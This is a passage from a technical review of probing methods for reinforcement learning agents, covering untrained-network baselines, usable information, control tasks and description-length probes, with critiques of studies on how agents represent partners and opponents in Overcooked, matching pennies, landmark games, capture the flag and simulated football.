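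Each of the eight possible histories produces a different value (move, stand, move gives 1.25), so the full history can be recovered from the unit's value. Partners that move more often also produce higher values on average, so a linear probe could already estimate their speed. An untrained GRU, the type of recurrent network Mon-Williams and colleagues used in their kitchen environment, behaves similarly because its gates start out roughly half open. The memory fades fast, and in the example an input from ten steps ago has a weight of only about 0.001. An untrained network is therefore a harder baseline to beat when probing for recent events than for events long past.

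Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much an untrained layer improves a probe's accuracy in ELMo, a recurrent language model. Probes given only the model's vectors for individual words identified parts of speech with 91.3 percent accuracy. Adding the trained recurrent layer raised accuracy to 97.8 percent, and adding the same layer with random weights raised it to 95.7 percent, about two thirds of the improvement.

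*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found an even smaller effect of training in a policy network that learned from reward to build molecules. Probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained copy, and the two networks' scores differed by no more than 0.036 on any property. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had changed the policy, but the probes didn't detect what it had learned.

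To run this baseline properly, the researcher feeds the trained agent's recorded observations into the untrained network. If the untrained network played for itself, it would produce different episodes, and the comparison would mix up memory with behaviour. The untrained network's probe also needs the same split as the main one, and one random initialisation isn't enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the procedure with $B$ random initialisations and computing

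$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 initialisations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to the language model BERT. Probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive better than random guessing, but none of their results differed significantly from those for 100 randomly initialised copies.

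If a probe performs equally well on the trained and untrained networks, the researcher cannot claim that training taught the agent to represent its partner. The agent may well still use the information, even if its architecture would have preserved it without training.

### The history sets a ceiling

With frozen weights and a fixed starting state, the hidden state is a function of the observations so far. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then says that

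$$I(\theta;h_t)\le I(\theta;\,o_1,\dots,o_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The network cannot add information about the partner. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the same point about language models, whose representations contain no more information about grammar than the sentence does, and they questioned whether probing was a well-founded enterprise at all.

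A hidden state can still beat the current observation, in two ways. It may contain information gathered at earlier steps, or it may present information in a form that is easier to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that captures ease of reading. Let $\mathcal V$ be the family of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. Then

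$$H_{\mathcal V}(\theta\mid h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[h](\theta)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(h\to\theta)=H_{\mathcal V}(\theta\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(\theta\mid h).$$

The first quantity is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family achieves, where $f[h](\theta)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the true type $\theta$ given $h$. The usable information is how much lower this loss is than that of the best predictor in the family that receives no input ($\varnothing$). If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase the usable information, just as decrypting a message makes it more useful to a reader without adding to its content.

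A small game shows how usable information can differ from mutual information. One co-player copies the focal agent's previous move, another does the opposite, and the focal agent moves at random. If cooperation is coded as +1 and defection as −1, the product of the agent's previous move and the co-player's reply is always +1 for the copier and −1 for the contrarian, so the history determines the type. But neither move alone is correlated with the type, so a logistic probe on the raw moves can do no better than give each type a probability of one half, and the usable information is 0 bits. If the network multiplies the two moves and stores the result, the same kind of probe can read off the type, and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

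Sobotka and colleagues compared their probe of language models with a linear predictor that saw only the raw game information. The predictor came close to the probe for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of its past moves, but stayed near chance for the opponent's type, which depends nonlinearly on those moves. Only the result for type suggests that the model had done some of the inference. An untrained network can also multiply past inputs together through random mixing, so a comparison with one is still needed.

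Subtracting one score from another can hide what the hidden state contributes. Suppose the current observation reveals which of two types the partner has in half of the episodes, and the hidden state has kept the type only in the other half. Either input alone allows 75 percent accuracy, so the difference is zero, although the two together allow 100 percent. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give the baseline $B$ to both probes and compute

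$$\text{Perf}([B;h])-\text{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0]),$$

where $\mathbf 0$ is a vector of zeros that takes the place of the hidden state. In the example this gives 25 points.

### How 90 percent becomes three points

The numbers in this example are invented. A probe uses an agent's hidden state at step 100 to predict whether the partner is fast or slow. The test set has 200 episodes, 120 of them with fast partners.

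| Probe's input | Accuracy | Lead of the trained agent | What a clear lead rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "fast") | 60% | 30 points | Guessing the commoner type |
| Trained agent's hidden state, shuffled labels | 59% | 31 points | A leak between training and test data |
| Current observation | 79% | 11 points | Reading the type from the present scene |
| Untrained network's hidden state (average of 20) | 86% | 4 points | Memory that needs no training |
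| Full history, linear probe | 87% | 3 points | Simple tallying by the probe |
| Trained agent's hidden state | 90% | | |

The probe reaches 90 percent accuracy on the trained network, which is 30 points better than guessing, but a probe on an untrained network already beats guessing by 26 points. If none of the 20 untrained networks reaches 90 percent, the p-value is 0.048, which is weak evidence that training the network improved the probe's accuracy.

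The hidden-state probe is right in 180 episodes and the history baseline in 174. The two probes might, for example, disagree on 20 episodes, with the hidden-state probe right in 13 of them. Twenty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The study therefore hasn't shown that the partner's speed is easier to read from the agent's hidden state than from the raw history.

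A large nonlinear predictor trained on the full history might reach 94 percent. This would show that the history allows predictions at least 4 points more accurate than those the linear probe makes from the hidden state. The agent may have discarded the extra information, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Linear or nonlinear?

A nonlinear probe can help to distinguish these possibilities. The common choice is a small neural network with one hidden layer,

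$$p(\theta\mid h)=\text{softmax}\big(W_2\,g(W_1h)\big),$$

where $g$ sets negative values to zero and softmax turns scores into probabilities as in the logistic probe. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a representation can contain a lot of information about a variable in a highly nonlinear form and still have little that a simple predictor can use. If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the information is there in such a form.

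A probe with a hidden layer has the usual drawback of powerful probes, which is that it can learn to do the computation itself. In the game with the copier and the contrarian, it can learn to compare the two moves. The baselines therefore have to use the nonlinear probe too, and their scores will often rise along with the main result.

Pimentel and colleagues argue for always using the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of the mutual information. That is right if the question is whether the information exists anywhere in the hidden state. Sobotka and colleagues prefer linear probes because the components of a language model begin by applying a linear map to its internal state, so they can directly use whatever a linear probe finds. The same applies to a recurrent agent that chooses its action through a single linear layer. This argument shows only that the policy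 could use the information, so a later test has to establish whether it does.

In practice, linear and nonlinear probes often give similar results. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang probed networks that had learned to simulate the video games Breakout and Pong, and found that nonlinear probes predicted features such as object positions only marginally better than linear ones. It makes sense to report the linear probe first, then add the nonlinear one to see whether the conclusion changes.

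### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with a task that has no real pattern to find. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. It can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

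$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity.

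The equivalent in a partner study is to toss a coin for each partner and train the probe to predict the result. If the data are split by episode, the control score shows how accurate the probe can be just by recognising individual partners. Under a split by partner, the control score should be at chance, because no probe can predict a new partner's coin toss. Splitting by partner therefore already removes most of what selectivity would measure.

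*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a language model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so one control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. This keeps the relationship between position and label but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels. This variant also suits pooled kitchens, because shuffling partner labels within each kitchen would show whether a probe tells partners apart or mostly recognises kitchens with many skilled partners.

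High selectivity needs cautious interpretation, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang's own results include a selectivity of 20.6 for a linear probe on an untrained network. Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that was the least selective on a control task, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. It attributes this conflict to the assumption that representations can't help with random labels. If an agent clearly distinguishes every partner, a probe can easily learn coin-toss labels for them, which lowers selectivity even though telling partners apart may be what the researcher hoped to find.

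### Description length

Voita and Titov's alternative measures both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits if their shared probe gave it probability $p$. With two types, a label takes 1 bit when the probe gives each type a probability of 0.5, and 0.15 bits when it gives the right type a probability of 0.9.

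In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first $t_1$ labels go without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on everything sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain. With blocks ending at $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, the total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{i}\big(\theta_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A representation from which the probe learns quickly gets a short code. A second version, the variational code, instead adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels. The two versions agreed closely in the experiments, and the online one needs only an ordinary probe.

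Description length can correct a misleading accuracy. With ELMo's word vectors and a large probe, accuracy was higher on the random labels (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7). But the online code for the random labels was much longer (302 kilobits against 173), because the probe needed far more examples to memorise them. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8 percent for the trained network and 95.7 for the untrained one, while the codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long.

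For a partner study, each block should contain whole episodes, preferably with partners that haven't appeared in earlier blocks. Otherwise a short code may only mean that the probe quickly learned to recognise a few individual partners.

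## Decoding who the partner is and how able it is

A partner's skill is a natural first target for a probe because a good teammate should take it into account and the simulator provides its true value. Mon-Williams and colleagues probed for it in their kitchen study, which also compares agents that had more reason to keep track of their partners with agents that had less.

### Assigning jobs in the kitchen

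Each partner in the study consists of two frozen networks. One puts ingredients in the pot, and the other fetches a bowl, fills it with soup and delivers it. The partner runs one network at a time, and the focal agent has an extra action that selects which one. A partner's ability at each job is measured by how many steps it waits between actions. For example, a partner that waits 1 step when adding ingredients and 9 when serving is quick at the first job and slow at the second.

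Mon-Williams and colleagues trained the agent five times in each of five kitchens and kept the network that earned the most reward. This agent, which had trained with many partners, made more soup than both a memoryless network and a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It also assigned jobs more sensibly, since the time its partners spent on each job corresponded more closely to which job they did faster.

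For the probes, they added a recurrent agent that had trained with the full range of partners but had no control over their jobs. They ran each recurrent agent for 20 episodes with each of 46 partners in every kitchen, and trained separate linear probes for the partner's two speeds. They scored the probes by "distance-aware" accuracy, which presumably gives some credit for near misses, though they don't state the formula.

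Probe accuracy rose during the episode for all three agents. It rose most for the agent that had varied partners and control over the partners' jobs, and least for the agent without control, which gained less than even the agent trained with a single partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model their partners when the environment rewards it, and they attribute that reward to the ability to influence the partner.

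### Why the agent without control might score lower

This explanation is plausible, but taking away the agent's control changes what it sees as well as its incentives. When the agent had no control, its partner switched jobs on a schedule, apparently halfway through each episode. Before the switch, the agent has seen its partner do only one job. Since the partner's speeds at the two jobs are independent, no probe could predict the other speed better than chance at that point, however good the agent's memory is. An agent that controls the jobs can have its partner try both early on.

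One could remove this difference by recording episodes in which the partner changes jobs at random times, feeding the same observations to all the networks, and probing each one. These episodes would differ more from some networks' training episodes than from others', so it would also help to probe the raw history of each agent's own episodes. If the history of the agent without control is less informative, that agent's low score is weak evidence of what it learned to remember.

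It is also unclear how much the partner's speeds matter to this agent. The agent can't reassign a slow server, but it can serve the soup itself. Training a copy that receives both speeds as inputs could measure how much they matter. If the copy earns hardly any more reward than the original, the incentive explanation becomes more convincing.

The probe score of the agent that trained with one partner is also puzzling, because nothing in its training rewarded telling partners apart. The score may only reflect what a recurrent network retains without being trained to. Probing an untrained network on the same episodes would test this. If the untrained network also beat the agent without control, training would have removed information about partners from that agent or made it harder to decode, which would be a more interesting result than a failure to add any.

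The small number of networks is another weakness. If Mon-Williams and colleagues kept one network per kitchen for each kind of agent, the comparison uses only five networks of each kind, and recording more episodes doesn't increase that number. Choosing the network with the highest reward may also favour networks that happened to track their partners well.

### The partner's speed or the agent's own decision?

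The agent with control computes its partner's job assignment from its own hidden state, so a probe might decode the assignment instead of the partner's speeds.

Suppose an agent always gives its partner the job that the partner does faster, and chooses at random with equal probability if the partner is equally fast at both. The partner's wait at each job is drawn independently from the six values used in training. If the agent has assigned the partner to ingredients, the probabilities for the partner's wait at that job are as follows.

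| Wait at ingredients (steps) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the assignment | 6/36 | 6/36 | 6/36 | 6/36 | 6/36 | 6/36 |
| After seeing it | 11/36 | 9/36 | 7/36 | 5/36 | 3/36 | 1/36 |

A probe that reads only the assignment can guess the exact wait 31 percent of the time (chance is 17 percent) and can tell the three shorter waits from the three longer ones 75 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). A probe on a hidden state that encoded only that the partner should do the ingredients would therefore easily beat the random-vector baseline.

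Such an agent would still have learned something about its partner, since it must have compared the two speeds somehow. But it would have kept only one bit, much less than a record of how able the partner is at each job. Mon-Williams and colleagues' two-dimensional maps of hidden states can't distinguish these two possibilities either, because they colour each point by the difference between the partner's two speeds, and a good assignment depends on that same difference.

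A simple control is to train and test the probe only on partners that are faster at ingredients. With six possible waits there are 15 such partners, and an ideal agent gives them all the same job, so the assignment doesn't distinguish between them. Five of the 15 wait one step on ingredients, so always guessing "one" is right a third of the time. A probe that clearly beats this must be using information other than the assignment. Real agents change the assignment during an episode, so the researcher should also give the baseline probe the full record of past assignments and check whether adding the hidden state improves its predictions.

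The test set should also contain new partners, because the study split its data by random seed, which put all 46 partners in both the training and test sets. A linear probe on 128 activations can generally fit any labels to 46 points, so if the hidden states formed a tight cluster for each partner, the probe could have memorised each partner's label.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports an intervention on the hidden state. For future work, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an agent with the final hidden state from an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. The evidence that the agent uses the information the probes found is indirect and comes from its job assignments and its reward.

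### Swapping the partner, and playing blind

Mon-Williams and colleagues also tested whether an agent can adjust when its partner changes. They trained an agent in episodes of 600 steps, and in half of these the partner changed at an unpredictable time. In the test, they replaced a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving with one that had the opposite profile at step 300. Soup production recovered after the swap in all three kitchens tested, and the agent shifted its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. The agent's hidden states also moved from the region typical of the first kind of partner towards the region typical of the second.

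The agent doesn't form an estimate of its partner early in the episode and keep it. However, the assignment changes along with the partner, so the change in hidden states could reflect either the new partner or the new assignment. A probe trained on single time steps from ordinary episodes could help separate the two by decoding the partner's speeds at each step after the swap. If the decoded speeds change well before the agent reassigns its partner, the probe isn't just reading the current assignment.

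In another experiment, the agents could observe only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. The partner only prepared ingredients, and its skill depended on how often it acted at random. With six new partners, ranging from flawless to completely random, recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. Recurrent agents trained with one partner averaged 5.8, and memoryless agents averaged 1.08.

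Mon-Williams and colleagues interpret this as partner modelling without sight, but they report no probe results for the blind agents, and the scores have other possible explanations. A blind agent needs memory even to track its own actions, so the memoryless agents' low score is weak evidence of partner modelling. And an agent that trained with many unreliable partners may have learned to prepare the ingredients itself every time, which works with any partner. A more direct test would check whether the same agent behaves differently with a skilled partner and an erratic one.

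### Five hundred opponents in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two coins. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Nobody can win more than half the time against an opponent that chooses at random, so a player can only do better by finding a pattern in the opponent's choices.

Ostrow, Yang and Seo (2022), in *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, trained a recurrent network of 128 units against 310 programmed opponents, with a new opponent every 150 rounds. The network receives only its own last choice and whether it won, which together reveal what the opponent chose. Like Weis and colleagues' agents in the prisoner's dilemma, it has to infer which opponent it is facing as it plays.

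The training opponents belong to three classes. Some repeat a fixed pattern of up to six choices, some choose with probabilities that depend on the last few rounds, and some look for biases in the agent's recent choices and exploit them. Another 193 opponents, from five other classes, appear only in testing. They include reinforcement learners and mimics, which copy the agent's choice from up to five rounds earlier.

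A logistic regression probe identified a training opponent's type with 95 percent accuracy after 20 rounds, about as long as the agent needed to adapt its play, and with 100 percent accuracy after 50 rounds. The same probe still worked after the agent had played 450 rounds against other opponents, so the network represents a familiar type in much the same way when the agent faces that type again.

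However, these types are easy to tell apart. Once the agent knows a pattern player's pattern, it can win every round, but it can win only about half its rounds against an opponent that exploits its biases. The chance of winning ten rounds in a row against such an opponent is about one in a thousand. A running count of recent wins could therefore account for much of the probe's accuracy, and the network receives those wins as input. Ostrow and colleagues compared their agent's rewards with those of an untrained network, but they don't report a probe on the untrained network or on the count of wins.

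Unlike Mon-Williams and colleagues, they did intervene on the hidden state. Let $W$ be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors for the directions the probe uses, so that $Ws_t$ gives the coordinates of the hidden state $s_t$ along those directions. They replaced these coordinates with $\hat c_t$, the coordinates for a different opponent:

$$s_{t+1}=s_t+W^\top(\hat c_t-Ws_t).$$

The rest of the hidden state stayed the same. The directions were perpendicular to the one that determines the agent's choice, so the change could affect play only indirectly. The agent's reward fell to chance, and the probe no longer identified the true opponent.

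Ostrow and colleagues conclude that the representation of the opponent has a causal role. The result makes it likely that something in these directions matters for play, but a large push in another direction might also have made the agent play badly. If the directions represent the opponent, the agent should start to play as it does against the opponent whose coordinates it received, and a drop in reward doesn't show whether it did.

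### Where unfamiliar opponents end up

To compare all 503 opponents, Ostrow and colleagues represented each one as a single point in the network's state space. After the agent had played an opponent for 50 rounds, they fed the network all 64 possible three-round sequences of choices and results (four possibilities per round). They then averaged the 64 resulting hidden states, which removes the direct effect of the last three rounds, although the win rate from the earlier rounds may still affect the average.

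The pattern players' points were unlike those of any other class. Only two of the five new classes closely resembled the training opponents. One was a more sophisticated version of the opponents that exploit biases, and the other was a class of reinforcement learners.

Individually, however, 129 of the 193 new opponents landed within a small distance of some training opponent. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses the strategy it learned for that neighbour, which they call template matching. They call it interpolation when an opponent is near no training opponent but close to where the network would put a player from a familiar class with new parameters, chosen to fit the opponent's behaviour. Another 42 opponents were far from both, which they call extrapolation.

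These 42 opponents produced hidden states near the edge of the region that training opponents occupy, but the ten directions that account for 95 percent of the variation among training opponents still accounted for about 92 percent among the new ones. Ostrow and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses what it learned from familiar opponents, and they tentatively suggest that it extrapolates to new ones. The network's activity might instead stay within a few directions whoever is playing, because its weights are fixed and it has only four possible inputs per round. Feeding it long random sequences would show how much of the overlap comes from the network's own dynamics.

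### Identity and skill in newer studies

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the untrained-network comparison that both of these studies lack. Their agent has a separate recurrent encoder that learns to predict the agent's own future rewards. They froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to identify the opponent from its output, using 1,600 episodes for training and 400 others for testing. In simplified poker, a predator-prey game and a food-gathering game, the classifier was more accurate than chance and than the same classifier on an untrained encoder. In poker, accuracy with the untrained encoder was near chance, so nearly all the information the classifier could read came from the encoder's training.

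That encoder's training used no opponent labels, so learning to predict one's own reward can be enough to make opponents distinguishable. Many ordinary reinforcement learning agents also learn to estimate future reward, which may be one way information about co-players gets into their activations. But this encoder had its own training objective, so the result doesn't establish that an ordinary policy network would also make opponents distinguishable. It also doesn't establish that the classifier would work for new opponents, because the agent had trained against the ones in the test.

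In Overcooked, a baseline that uses only the partner's past behaviour may be hard to beat. *ReCollab* (2025) found that a linear classifier could distinguish types of partner there using hand-designed features of their behaviour.

The classifier that Zhang and colleagues used to predict the partner's training stage became more accurate over the episode for their agent, but they did not find this in an agent that had trained only with itself. Both agents see the mess that a beginner leaves in the kitchen, so the state of the kitchen alone doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed. Unlike the other agent, Zhang and colleagues' agent trained with varied partners and learned to predict the next state of the kitchen, including the partner's movements. They also trained a version without the prediction task but report only how well it cooperated. Probing that version would show whether training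 with varied partners is enough to produce the rise in accuracy.

They then applied the classifier to the agent's activations from games with people. The participants it classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The relationship was loose and relied on self-reports, but the test was demanding because they had trained the classifier only on artificial partners.

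Language models can also carry information about who a co-player is. Sobotka and colleagues tested them on The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide this. Linear probes identified that player more accurately than the models did when asked directly. So even when researchers can ask an agent about its co-players, they may learn less than they would from a probe.

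It remains unclear how often agents learn this much about their partners without being explicitly trained to. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for cooperation with unfamiliar partners, compared a standard learning method with LIAM and MeLIBA, two methods that explicitly train a model of the partner. The explicit models made little difference in a food-gathering game and lowered the score in a small version of Hanabi. *JaxAHT* notes that this fits Mon-Williams and colleagues' finding, since an agent that already models its partner doesn't need an extra module. But the modules also wouldn't help if partners hardly mattered in those games. And MeLIBA clearly beat the standard method in Overcooked, where Mon-Williams and colleagues found partner modelling without any module. Both studies used the Cramped Room and Coordination Ring kitchens. They used different partners, but the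 standard agent in *JaxAHT* evidently lacked something useful.

Agents with memory can also fail to coordinate. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents that base their actions on past interaction and found that they failed to make the inferences about partners needed to coordinate in OvercookedV2. It recommends training that rewards agents for seeking information about a partner early on. Probing the tested agents' activations could help show whether they never identified their partners or identified them but failed to act on that information.

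## Decoding intentions, past actions and future actions

A partner's type stays the same for a whole episode, but its intentions can change at any step, so a probe for intentions needs a label at each step. Researchers usually take what the partner later did in the recorded episode as what it had intended. Matiisen and colleagues used such labels in 2018, in the first direct test of whether agents trained by reinforcement learning represent each other's intentions.

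### Three agents and three landmarks

Three agents move around a flat area and have to cover three landmarks between them. Their shared reward is higher when every landmark has an agent close to it, and each collision lowers it. Each agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents relative to itself. Because the observation leaves out the other agents' velocities and the network has no memory, the network has no information about which way they are moving, and anything it represents about their destinations has to come from a single observation.

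After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues froze the networks and recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For every step, they trained linear probes to predict which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. Probes on the first of the network's two hidden layers were right 50 to 70 percent of the time (chance is 33 percent) and improved as the episode went on. Probes on the second layer, which presumably has more to do with choosing the action, did worse. Probes on the observation and on the agent's own actions stayed close to chance. In the 2022 journal version, Matiisen and colleagues report 55 to 80 percent for the first layer.

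The first layer can't contain more information than the observation it is computed from, so its advantage must lie in the form of the information. Suppose a co-player at position $a$ goes to whichever landmark is nearest. It is nearer to landmark $l_1$ than to $l_2$ if

$$\lVert a-l_1\rVert^2-\lVert a-l_2\rVert^2=\lVert l_1\rVert^2-\lVert l_2\rVert^2-2\,a\cdot(l_1-l_2)<0 .$$

This expression multiplies positions by each other, which a linear probe on the raw coordinates cannot do. The hidden units are nonlinear functions of the coordinates, so a weighted sum of them can approximate the expression more closely.

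Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents learned a transformation that makes intentions explicit. However, 128 nonlinear units with random weights would also give a linear probe more features to use than the raw coordinates. They compared the trained layer with the observation but not with an untrained layer, so we don't know how much of the transformation was learned.

### Whose plan does the probe read?

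Chance is also a weak baseline here because the probes could decode the focal agent's own destination, generally more accurately than the other agents' destinations. When the three agents end up on different landmarks, ruling out the focal agent's landmark is enough to predict a co-player's destination correctly half the time. The agent's own plan could therefore explain accuracies at the bottom of the 50 to 70 percent range, but not at the top. A cleaner test would use only episodes in which the focal agent ended on landmark 1 and a given co-player ended on 2 or 3, and have the probe predict which of those two landmarks the co-player reached.

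The label is also a problem, because it records where the co-player ended up, which may not be where it first intended to go. A co-player might head for landmark 1, find the focal agent already there, and turn towards landmark 2. Its label is "2" from the first step, although it spent most of the episode going to landmark 1. A probe that matches this label early on has predicted how the conflict would end, which depends partly on the focal agent's own choice. The corridor experiment avoided this by assigning each agent a private goal. Where the environment assigns no goals, the researcher could probe the co-player's own network for its current plan and use the result as the label for the focal agent's probe, though any errors in the first probe would carry over into the label.

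Even at the last step, when the co-players have mostly reached their landmarks, the probes' accuracy stayed well below 100 percent. The journal version suggests that an agent only needs to represent whether its own landmark will be free, not which landmark each co-player is heading to. If so, a better target for the probes would have been whether another agent will take that landmark.

### Habits and unfamiliar partners

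The first probe results in this study looked even better, but they were meaningless because the agents tended to take the same landmarks in every episode, so a probe could do well by always predicting an agent's usual landmark. In one training run, one agent took the same landmark in 99 percent of successful episodes, and the other two each took one landmark about three quarters of the time.

The accuracies above therefore come from agents trained with shuffling, which changes the order of the agents from episode to episode. The journal version attributes the slightly better than chance results for observations and actions to landmark preferences that remained despite the shuffling.

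The habits also made the agents worse at working with unfamiliar partners. In one test, each agent played with two scripted agents that went straight to fixed landmarks and left only one free. The agent with the 99 percent habit succeeded in 78 percent of episodes when its favourite landmark was free, but in only 5 and 2 percent when one of the other two was. Averaged over five training runs, ordinary agents succeeded 55 percent of the time with the partners they had trained with and 31 percent with the scripted ones. Agents trained with shuffling succeeded 43 and 40 percent of the time, respectively. Training a group of several networks for each position, which should expose agents to more varied partners, produced 61 and 30 percent, so it did not improve success with the scripted partners.

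Matiisen and colleagues report no readout results for the games with scripted partners. Such results could help explain why the focal agent fails to adapt to those partners. If the probe correctly predicted the scripted agents' landmarks but the focal agent still went to its usual one, the problem would be how the agent used the information.

### Capture the flag

Larger systems soon followed, with many more features to decode. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in teams of two. Players see a three-dimensional maze from their own point of view, and a team scores by carrying the opponents' flag back to its base. The agents had recurrent networks and trained in a population of 30, with changing teammates and opponents.

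The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate, and asked each at five time offsets, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. They fitted a logistic regression to predict each of the 200 resulting features from the agent's hidden state, splitting the data by episode. Features of the past were particularly easy to decode. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for an agent that had trained only against itself.

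The time offsets are short, since 20 frames is at most 1.3 seconds at 15 observations per second. A player carrying a flag now was probably carrying it a second ago, so a probe for the recent past can score well by decoding the present state. Testing only on moments when the decoded feature had just changed would distinguish information about the past from information about the present.

Jaderberg and colleagues repeated the analysis during training and found that the agents' activations first contained information about their own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Information about tagging opponents (which sends them back to their base) and about the teammate's situation appeared later. This order is expected if agents first learn what earns reward soonest, though an agent also sees its own base more often than any other place.

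A single neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag, so this finding seems to be directly about a partner. After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games one neuron was enough. A neuron counted as selective in this sense only if a simple threshold on its activity classified more than 97 percent of time steps correctly.

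This neuron may represent what the teammate is doing, but a simpler possibility is that it stores a past event signalled by the agent's reward. The network receives its own previous reward as an input, and the reward has a separate value for each of 13 game events, one of which is a teammate picking up the flag. The neuron could switch on when that reward arrives and off when the flag is captured or lost. One test would be to withhold the reward input briefly when the teammate picks up the flag in plain view, and see whether the neuron still switches on.

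### What footballers keep and what they lose

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) includes the baseline that the capture-the-flag results most obviously need, a probe trained on the agents' observations. The players are simulated human bodies with 56 controllable joints, playing two against two. For each feature of the game, the researchers trained a linear probe on the last five observations, and both a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe on the hidden state. The scores below are balanced accuracies, so chance is 50 percent.

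| Feature | Observations, linear | Hidden state, linear | Hidden state, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate is closest to the ball | 62% | 84% | 85% |
| Opponent is closest to the ball | 62% | 80% | 79% |
| Opponent is intercepting the ball | 71% | 79% | 81% |
| Teammate is on the ground | 87% | 79% | 81% |
| Opponent is on the ground | 85% | 68% | 69% |

Most features were easier to decode from the hidden state. Identifying the player closest to the ball requires comparing distances, like identifying the nearest landmark in Matiisen and colleagues' task, and it matters when an agent decides whether to chase the ball or leave it to its teammate. Whether another player had fallen was harder to decode from the hidden state. A nonlinear probe hardly helped, so the difficulty was not just that the information was encoded nonlinearly. Liu and colleagues suggest that this feature matters less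 for behaviour.

That is a reasonable guess, but an untrained network might produce some of the same pattern, because mixing inputs nonlinearly can make comparisons easier to decode and obscure details that were plain in the input. The random split of time steps also put moments from the same match in both the training and test data, though a linear probe has limited capacity to memorise 500,000 time steps.

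In a separate behavioural test, Liu and colleagues moved one object to a random place on the pitch and measured how much the player's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to below 5 and about 10. The policy had clearly come to depend on where the other players were, which the probes alone couldn't establish. But the players can see these positions, and the test doesn't show whether they respond to what the others are about to do.

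They trained probes to predict later features of the game from the current hidden state, and the probes were more accurate for stronger players. They interpret this as a link between anticipating the game and playing it well. However, the comparison within one population includes only five agents, and each agent's probes used recordings of its own matches. Strong players fall over less and keep the ball longer, so their matches may be easier to predict. Feeding the same recorded matches to all the networks would remove any such difference in predictability.

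### Own plans and enemy forecasts in Dota 2

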